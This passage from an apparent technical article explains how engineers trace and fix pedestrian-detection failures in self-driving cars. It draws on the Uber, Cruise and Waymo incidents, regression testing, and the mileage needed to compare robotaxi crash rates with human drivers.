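3. Find the first stage that went wrong, working forward from the sensors. If the lidar returned plenty of points from the worker but the detector reported nothing, the failure began in detection.
4. Change one factor at a time. Engineers can replace the strips with white tape and leave everything else alone. They can also insert a correct detection into the recording and check whether the car would then brake. If it wouldn't, there is a second fault further along.
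5. Predict fresh cases in writing. If glare from the strips is the cause, the car should also miss a child wearing them, and it should detect the worker once tape covers them.
6. Test those predictions, with enough repeats to rule out luck. If one fails, engineers need a new explanation and new cases to test it on.
7. Ask why development did not catch the fault. The training data, the requirement or the tests may have left out such workers, or someone may have known about the problem and accepted it. Other faults may have slipped through the same gap.

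### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushing a bicycle crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car approached at about 45 mph, hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
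| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
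| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Darkness does not explain this sequence well. The radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, and the lidar, which needs no street lighting, detected her 0.4 seconds later. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site and could see a colleague in similar dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres. That officer knew to look for someone, but the street lighting was good enough to see by.

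Darkness may still have contributed. The woman became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, so the cameras could have done little to help classify her before then. Rerunning the encounter in daylight would have tested whether darkness contributed.

The software's first error was in classifying the woman. Each time it changed her classification, it erased her track history, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. It had no way to assign her the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could have projected her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

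Unlike "it was dark", the explanation that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian leads to specific predictions. The software should also fail at noon if it keeps reclassifying a person pushing a bicycle, and it should do better with someone on foot whom it consistently classifies as a pedestrian.

Neither of the two simulations run after the crash tested those predictions. When Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. But this version kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and included other changes made since March. The replay cannot show which change prevented the collision. Keeping the history might not have been enough, because the old software predicted that she would follow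 the lane even when it had a short history of her movement.

Volvo, which built the car, simulated its automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that Uber had switched off during automated driving. Volvo ran 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Twenty variations are better evidence than one replay, but Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation could not show whether they would have detected her. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, partly addressed this with track tests, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

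The NTSB's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the one-second braking delay mattered. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the woman. If it had braked at once, with the same limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have made the crash only slightly less severe. Immediate braking with the higher limit that Uber adopted later would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, however, the car was still 74 metres away, nearly twice the distance it needed to stop, so correct prediction then would have prevented the crash.

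Uber had many chances to find the fault. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators met people crossing away from crosswalks "routinely", according to one passage of the NTSB's report, or "occasionally", according to another. Uber used moving dummies to train its operators for such encounters, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It relied on operators to catch the software's mistakes, but in late 2017 it cut from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video of them at work. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone.

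The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, which resulted from an inadequate safety culture. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. But a developer planning to remove the operator has to explain why the software failed, because nobody will be there to compensate for it.

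### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tracked a pedestrian for about 36 seconds, then lost track of her after another car hit her. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

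The woman walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. It stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and classified her only intermittently after that. She re-entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

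Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking when she entered its lane, although Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her". She was then about 6.6 metres ahead, and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 4.8 metres to stop, which left about 0.2 seconds to react. Even braking as hard as a dry road allows would have left only about 0.4 seconds, so a car that waits for someone to enter its lane would have to react extremely fast. If the car had braked when the Nissan hit her, it would have had another two seconds.

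The dragging had a different cause. The woman was under the car after the impact, but the software classified the collision as a side impact. According to Exponent's findings, quoted by The Autopian, the lidars used for collision detection could pick up only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, just before impact. The software responded by pulling over instead of staying put. A mapping error also kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her roughly 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early because one of its wheels was slipping against her legs. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

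Cruise recalled the software and told the regulator that the updated car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident" (NHTSA, 2025). This claim concerns an event the engineers already knew about, and it fits at least two explanations of the failure. Cruise says the software misread the direction of the collision. Koopman makes the broader criticism that the car moved off without a human's approval after losing track of a pedestrian who had just been hit beside it.

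These explanations predict different failures. If someone trips in front of a stationary robotaxi and disappears from its lidar, the car should be safe on Cruise's explanation, because there has been no collision to misread, but on Koopman's it might drive over them. A test with a dummy could have distinguished the two, but NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operating, and did not report such a test.

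The company's handling of the evidence also delayed a full account. Within seconds, the car sent its remote assistance centre a three-second video that covered only the collision. Staff connected to the car while it was still pulling over and seem to have realised almost at once that it was dragging the pedestrian. Cruise's crisis team did not realise this until early the next morning.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it fully and clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless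 permit on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof of an intent to mislead. It interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Its clients included Cruise and General Motors, as Smith (2024) points out in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The finding about intent is therefore based largely on evidence from one side, although Cruise did send NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting.

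### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

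Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, the car did not fail to detect her. But neither Waymo nor the NTSB gave a time for the detection.

If the car braked at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph took 0.7 seconds and 3.6 metres. If it also took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to react, it must have detected her roughly 6 to 7 metres before the point of impact. This is consistent with Waymo's account but doesn't confirm it, because she may have been visible earlier. To settle the question, investigators need to know when the sensors first picked up any part of her body, when the software first had a stable track of her, and when it commanded the brakes.

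Even if Waymo is right about the detection, there is still the question of whether the car should have been going more slowly. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 12 metres before it. Given the same warning distance and braking, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped with less than a metre to spare. Waymo says that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only how fast a driver reacts in the same situation, so it does not show how fast a careful driver would have been going past a queue of cars outside a school.

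NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The agency said it would examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, including whether it keeps to speed limits, and how Waymo responded after the impact. It did not list late detection as a suspected defect. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account on 3 March. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. NHTSA's later recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), concerns a different problem.

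### Heat maps and other explanations of neural networks

In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators could trace much of the failure to rules that engineers had written. A neural network has no such rule for recognising a coat, so engineers use other methods to study what affects its output. The most familiar is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected a result. One way to make one is to calculate how much the network's confidence score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover one small patch at a time, rerun the network and record how much the score changes.

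Misses are hard to explain with a saliency map because there is no detection to analyze. Engineers have to choose a score to study, usually the network's "pedestrian" score where the person was standing. If that score is close to zero everywhere they check, the map may show little except noise.

Even a clear map can fit several causes. Suppose the map for the missed road worker lights up along the reflective strips. The strips may have dazzled the camera, broken up the outline of the body or looked like road signs. All three causes would produce the same map, so engineers would still need experiments such as the white-tape test to tell which one was responsible.

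Engineers should also check that a saliency map reflects what the network has learned. They can replace the network's trained weights with random ones and make the map again. If the map hardly changes, the method is probably just tracing edges in the image.

Covering part of an image tests the network directly, so it gives stronger evidence than calculating the effect of tiny changes. But a grey square over someone's legs makes the image unlike anything in the training data, and the square itself may lower the detection score. An image generator can make a more natural change, such as a different coat, but it may also alter the outline or lighting. The most reliable check is to photograph a real person in both coats, in the same place and pose.

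Some recent methods describe failures in words instead of colours. The 2025 slice search by Gannamaneni and colleagues, for example, can link misses to clothing colour, but this link is only a correlation. If people in dark coats appear mostly in night-time images, the coat may have nothing to do with the misses. Controlled simulator tests, like those Bennaceur and colleagues ran in 2026, come closer to establishing causes, but only for the conditions the researchers vary.

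A heat map also covers only the network it was made for. In Tempe, a heat map of the camera network might have helped explain why the software did not recognise a woman with a bicycle, but it could not have shown that the tracker was discarding her earlier positions.

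## Fixing the failure and proving that the fix works

The right fix for a missed pedestrian depends on which stage of the system failed. After changing the software, engineers need to show that it detects the people it used to miss and still detects everyone else. Fifty trials without a miss prove little. Waymo has twice announced fixes for other kinds of failure, and each time similar incidents followed.

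### Choosing a fix

| Fix | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | The sensors record the person clearly, but the network does not recognise them | The network memorises the new images, or gets worse at detecting other people |
| New sensor or fusion rule | A sensor records too little, or the software discards a correct detection | False alarms increase, or both sensors miss the same person |
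| Separate obstacle detector | The car misses people who look unfamiliar | The car brakes for harmless objects, or predicts a person's movement badly |
| Lower speed | The car detects people too late | The car still hits people it never detects |
| Excluding the condition | No reliable fix is ready | The car meets the condition without warning |

### Training on more examples

Ten people in yellow capes among 100,000 pedestrians are too few to influence training much. If the developer adds 990 more people in capes, missing all 1,000 adds about one percentage point to the detector's miss rate, so training does far more to correct the error. Showing the network the original ten images a hundred times each has a similar effect, but the network may memorize those ten images instead of learning to detect people in capes.

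The new images also need variety. If everyone in a cape is standing on the same test track, the network may learn to associate the track with pedestrians. Engineers should photograph many people and capes in many places, and include pictures of the same places with nobody there.

Synthetic images cost less than real ones and come with exact labels, because the program that draws each person also records their position. But the network also learns any mistakes in the drawing. For example, training on Mohamed and Huang's artificial fog did not make detectors better in real fog. A developer should train the network with and without the synthetic images, then compare how well the two versions detect people in real images.

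Retraining can cause a regression, which is a loss of performance somewhere else. A network uses the same internal numbers to recognise everyone, so adjusting them for people in capes also changes its scores for people in coats. In the work by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, extra pedestrian training helped with people whose ankles were hidden but widened the gap in miss rates between people seen side-on and people facing the car. That gap can widen even while misses fall in both groups, so engineers need each group's miss rate before and after retraining.

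### Changing the sensors or adding an obstacle detector

If a camera records only a few bright bars where a road worker is standing, a better exposure setting or another sensor might recover the missing detail, but more training images will not. The added sensor has to detect the particular people the camera misses, so its overall detection rate is a poor guide to how much it will help.

Suppose the camera software misses 6% of workers wearing reflective strips, and a radar detects 80% of all workers. If the radar also detects 80% of the workers the camera misses, using both reduces the miss rate to 1.2%. If it detects only half of them, perhaps because the workers the camera misses tend to stand beside parked trucks, the miss rate falls only to 3%.

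A new camera changes the colours and noise in the images, so the developer may have to retrain the network and repeat all its tests. A new rule for combining camera and radar data is quicker to install. If the new rule makes the car brake for anything the radar detects, the car will brake for more pedestrians in glare, but also for more drain covers. Engineers may then tighten the rule to make the ride smoother, and so cause the car to miss some of those pedestrians again.

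A separate obstacle detector looks for anything solid in the road, whatever it is. One design uses lidar to estimate the road surface, then reports any group of points that rises more than 20 centimetres above it. The detector doesn't have to recognise someone in a cape or costume as a person, so it suits failures caused by unfamiliar clothing.

Such a detector still depends on its lidar, which can't detect black cloth that reflects too little light. Someone lying in the road may barely exceed the detector's minimum height, but lowering that minimum would make the car brake for more litter and leaves. The car also needs a cautious rule for predicting how an unidentified object will move, which Uber's software lacked in Tempe.

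### Slowing down or staying away

A lower speed limit can make up for late detection. Suppose a car gets a stable track of workers in reflective strips only by 45 metres away, instead of the required 65. With a 2-metre margin, it can stop in time from about 59 km/h on a wet road with moderate grip. The developer could therefore limit it to 55 km/h wherever it might meet such workers. But if the car never detects a worker, the lower speed only makes the impact less severe. A rule to slow down near roadworks also fails if the car does not recognise the roadworks.

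Keeping cars out of conditions they may not handle safely can protect people while engineers develop a better fix. In 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the interim, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

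Excluding a condition from the fleet's service works best when the developer can predict it, as is often possible with heavy rain. The developer can't predict which pedestrians will wear reflective strips, but it can keep its cars away from planned roadworks at night. This won't cover emergency repairs, such as work on a burst water main, because they won't be mapped in advance. A fleet that avoids roadworks also stops recording them, so the developer needs another source of test cases, such as recordings from cars with a safety driver.

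### Testing on new cases

Engineers should judge a fix with a held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in building, tuning or choosing the fix. A ten-second recording at ten frames a second contains 100 nearly identical images. If these are divided at random between training and testing, the network can pass the test by memorizing the person in the recording. The developer should keep all images of a given person, outfit or place in the same set.

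Repeating only the encounters that the old software failed can also mislead engineers. Suppose the software misses each worker at random 6% of the time. In 1,000 staged encounters, it will miss about 60 workers. If engineers stage those 60 encounters again without changing the software, it will detect the worker in about 56. If they had installed a useless fix first, they might have credited it with the improvement. They should run the old software again alongside the new.

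The test should also include cases related to the original failure. If glare from reflective strips caused the misses, a good fix should also work for a child in a reflective jacket, a kneeling worker and a cyclist with reflective ankle bands. If it works only for standing adults in one brand of workwear, the network has probably just learned to recognize that outfit. Engineers can take these cases from the predictions they made when establishing the cause.

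### Comparing the old and new software

Engineers can replay the same recordings through both versions and see which people each one missed. The invented results below cover 10,000 people.

| Group | People | Old software missed | New software missed | Newly detected | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective strips at night | 500 | 30 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Other adults at night | 4,000 | 40 | 38 | 6 | 4 |
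| Children at night | 500 | 5 | 17 | 1 | 13 |
| Everyone by day | 5,000 | 25 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 82 | 39 | 21 |

The fix cut the miss rate for people wearing reflective strips from 6% to 0.6%, and total misses fell by 18%. But the miss rate for children at night rose from 1% to 3.4%. A developer that checked only the total would have released the new version.

Using the same cases for both versions also makes it easier to rule out luck. The two versions gave different results for 14 of the children, and the new version did worse on 13 of them. If both versions were equally good with children, a split at least this bad for the new one would happen about once in 1,100 tests.

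A full regression run repeats every test the old software had to pass, including those for false alarms and needless stops. It should use the exact version the developer plans to release, with the tracking and planning software connected. For example, a retrained detector may detect pedestrians earlier but locate them less consistently, which could cause the tracker to lose track of them. Tests of whether the car stops in time have to take place in simulation or on a track.

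### How many trials are enough

Suppose the old software missed 6% of workers in reflective strips, and the new software detects all 50 workers in a held-out test. If the fix did nothing, the chance of detecting all 50 would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. The result is reasonable evidence that the fix helped, but it doesn't show how much.

The upper 95% confidence bound is the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with the result. With no misses in n trials, it is the rate p at which a perfect score would happen 5% of the time:

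(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 50 trials, the bound is 5.8%, so the new software could still be almost as bad as the old. The table shows how slowly the bound falls with more trials, and how long the trials would take at 40 track runs a day.

| Trials without a miss | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate | Days of track testing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.5 |
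| 300 | 1.0% | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 750 |

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. The sample requirement sets a limit of one in 10,000, and showing on the track that a car meets it would take more than two years for a single combination of light, posture and clothing. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on recordings and simulation to show such low rates, and use track tests to check how far to trust those two methods.

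One miss in 300 trials raises the bound to 1.6%. A developer that wants to allow for one miss and still show a miss rate below 1% needs about 473 trials, and has to choose that number before starting. If it keeps testing until the bound falls below 1%, the bound no longer has its stated confidence level.

Even software with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing the test by missing at least one person in 300 trials. If the developer keeps making small changes and retesting, a useless change may pass by chance. When engineers try ten useless fixes, each on 50 new workers, there is a 37% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Someone outside the engineering team should keep the final test cases secret and replace them after each failed attempt.

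The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten outfits tested 30 times each. If the outfit alone determines whether the car detects someone, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. Adding outfits would help far more than repeating tests with the same ten.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's recall over school buses resulted from a regression in software it released in August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

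The first known case came on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars. The fix made staying stopped for a school bus take priority over moving out of the way. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It wrote that it had released the fix after "successful validation", but did not report how many tests it ran or how many failures occurred.

The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In December, Waymo said that the updates it had made by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It also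 refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

A Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a different immediate reason. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. The November fix could have worked as Waymo described without preventing this. A test of related conditions should have covered every way a stopped car might start moving again, including a wrong answer from a person.

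On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into whether Waymo's fix was adequate (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that it would investigate their causes (Claims Journal). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

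The incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5. To measure the effect, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

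Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A car can pass a school bus without being cited, as happened in the first known case, and fewer school buses run when schools close for the summer.

A fix can also pass a sensible test and then fail regularly in a large fleet. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. Suppose they met a stopped school bus every 2,000 miles, and the corrected software wrongly passed one bus in 500. The software would have a 55% chance of completing 300 test encounters without a failure, but the fleet would wrongly pass an average of two buses a week.

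Waymo described a fault in how the cars decided when to move. It says the sensors and software for detecting people kept working as the cars passed the buses, and no regulator has shown that these cars failed to detect a pedestrian.

### Waymo's construction-zone recall

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to help its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

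Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also improved how it handled planned closures and gave remote assistants a larger role. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. Bay Area freeway trips were due to resume around the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

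*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In early November, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, despite the corrective action taken after May. Waymo could still carry passengers on other streets.

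To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), it must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timetable. The DMV also doesn't appear to have announced a required number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

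Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

The October and November incidents, 11 in 40 days or about one every 3.6 days, give a rough idea of how much evidence Waymo might need. If incidents were independent and the cars drove as much on freeways as before, 11 days without one would be reasonable evidence of some improvement, and it would take about 109 days without one to show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. But several cars can enter the same closure one after another, so Waymo should count the closures its cars meet as well as the days they drive. It would also need to check separately that its cars respond properly to police and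 emergency vehicles.

The cars entered places they should have stayed out of because workers might be on foot there, which leaves pedestrian detection less time to prevent a collision. As with the school buses, no regulator has shown that the cars failed to detect a pedestrian.

Later in November, Waymo issued another recall for driving in closed freeway lanes. It covered 4,488 cars and included the company's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall had covered only the fifth. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

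## What miles driven can and cannot show about pedestrian safety

Tests before deployment can only estimate how often a fleet will hit people. Once the cars carry passengers, their crash record measures it directly. Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars injure pedestrians less often than human drivers do in the same cities, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Its overall crash rate could also be low even if the cars often fail to detect a particular group of people, such as road workers at night.

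### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The newest figures, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, run to the end of June. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 93 such crashes. That is one per 39 million miles for Waymo and one per 2.9 million for human drivers, a reduction of 93%.

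Chance could have noticeably changed a count as small as seven. If the estimate of 93 for human drivers is right, the exact 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 97%.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already used this method on 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian injury crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types they studied.

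The human figure, or benchmark, takes four steps to build.

1. Researchers collect police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and all of those vehicles' miles are in the human total, whereas Waymo's total contains only its own.
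3. They raise the number of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint from July. They read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They then compared Waymo's reportable crashes with police-reported crashes across each urban area. Counting crashes of all kinds, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile.

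For pedestrians alone, the study had too little data to reach a conclusion.

| | Waymo's figures | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Pedestrian crashes counted | 7, all with a reported injury | 1, possibly police-reportable |
| Expected from human drivers | 93 | 4.2 |
| Difference | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% confidence interval | 85% to 97% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

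The pedestrian result also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Across all companies, including cars with safety drivers, they found 39 crashes in which a car touched a pedestrian and judged 33 of them too minor for anyone to report. Only one Waymo crash remained in the comparison, so judging one more to be reportable would have doubled Waymo's rate.

### Objections to the human benchmark

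Companies report minor contacts that a human driver would ignore, so a simple count makes driverless cars look worse than they are. Limiting the comparison to injuries reduces this problem but relies on the 32% correction, a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human figure falls from 93 to about 63, and Waymo still has 89% fewer pedestrian injury crashes.

The choice of roads matters much more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, partly because they didn't correct for unreported crashes and partly because their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Their human rate for crashes involving pedestrians, across all four cities they studied, is 0.084 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's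 seven would be a reduction of 69%, with an interval of roughly 37% to 88%. This comparison disadvantages Waymo because its cars concentrate on streets where more people walk. Waymo therefore still has a lower crash rate than human drivers when the benchmark is much lower, but the 93% figure depends on how well the fourth step matches the roads.

Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. This is a serious gap when studying failures to detect pedestrians at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. The data cannot show whether this is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night or because they drive worse at night.

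Another objection is that Waymo wrote the peer-reviewed papers and supplies the mileage. But federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it publishes the files that outsiders need to repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues selected the crashes themselves but still had to rely on Waymo's mileage. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies, so the two groups are not entirely separate.

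Critics also consider the average driver too low a standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that its cars replace average drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

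Insurance data offer a somewhat stricter test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Those claims cover everyone hurt, so they do not show pedestrian injuries separately.

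An empty car can hurt a pedestrian just as badly as an occupied one. A common objection to robotaxi statistics, that empty cars leave fewer people to injure, therefore matters little for pedestrians, even though about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty.

### What other companies publish

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison with human drivers. Of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, Waymo had 488 and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53. Waymo drove far more, so these counts don't show that Zoox is safer.

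Industry-wide totals are no better as evidence of pedestrian safety. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 federal incident reports for automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Fleets grew quickly in those years, so the rise may only reflect more driving. Waymo accounted for 68% of the reports and about 49% of the miles in an industry association's total. That could mean Waymo's cars are less safe, or that the other companies' miles include easier roads or cars with safety drivers.

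*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers, which doesn't require mileage. Its results point in the same direction as Waymo's for junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes. But a mix cannot give a crash rate. If a company hit twice as many pedestrians and had twice as many crashes of every other type, its mix would stay the same.

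Older data from San Francisco show that one company's safety record is not enough to judge another's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used mileage that companies had reported to California's regulators. Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in the city, although both had driven only about a million miles or less.

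### Why deaths need so many miles

In the United States, drivers kill about 0.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles, or one every 500 million miles. The 3/n bound used for test trials works for miles too, with n as the number of miles driven without a death. Showing a rate no worse than the human one therefore takes

3 ÷ (0.2 per 100 million miles) = 1.5 billion miles

without a single pedestrian death. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 2.4 billion miles.

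| Miles without a pedestrian death | Highest death rate still compatible, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30,000 times as high |
| 10 million | 150 times as high |
| 271.3 million | 5.5 times as high |
| 1.5 billion | The same |
| 3 billion | Half |
| 15 billion | One-tenth |

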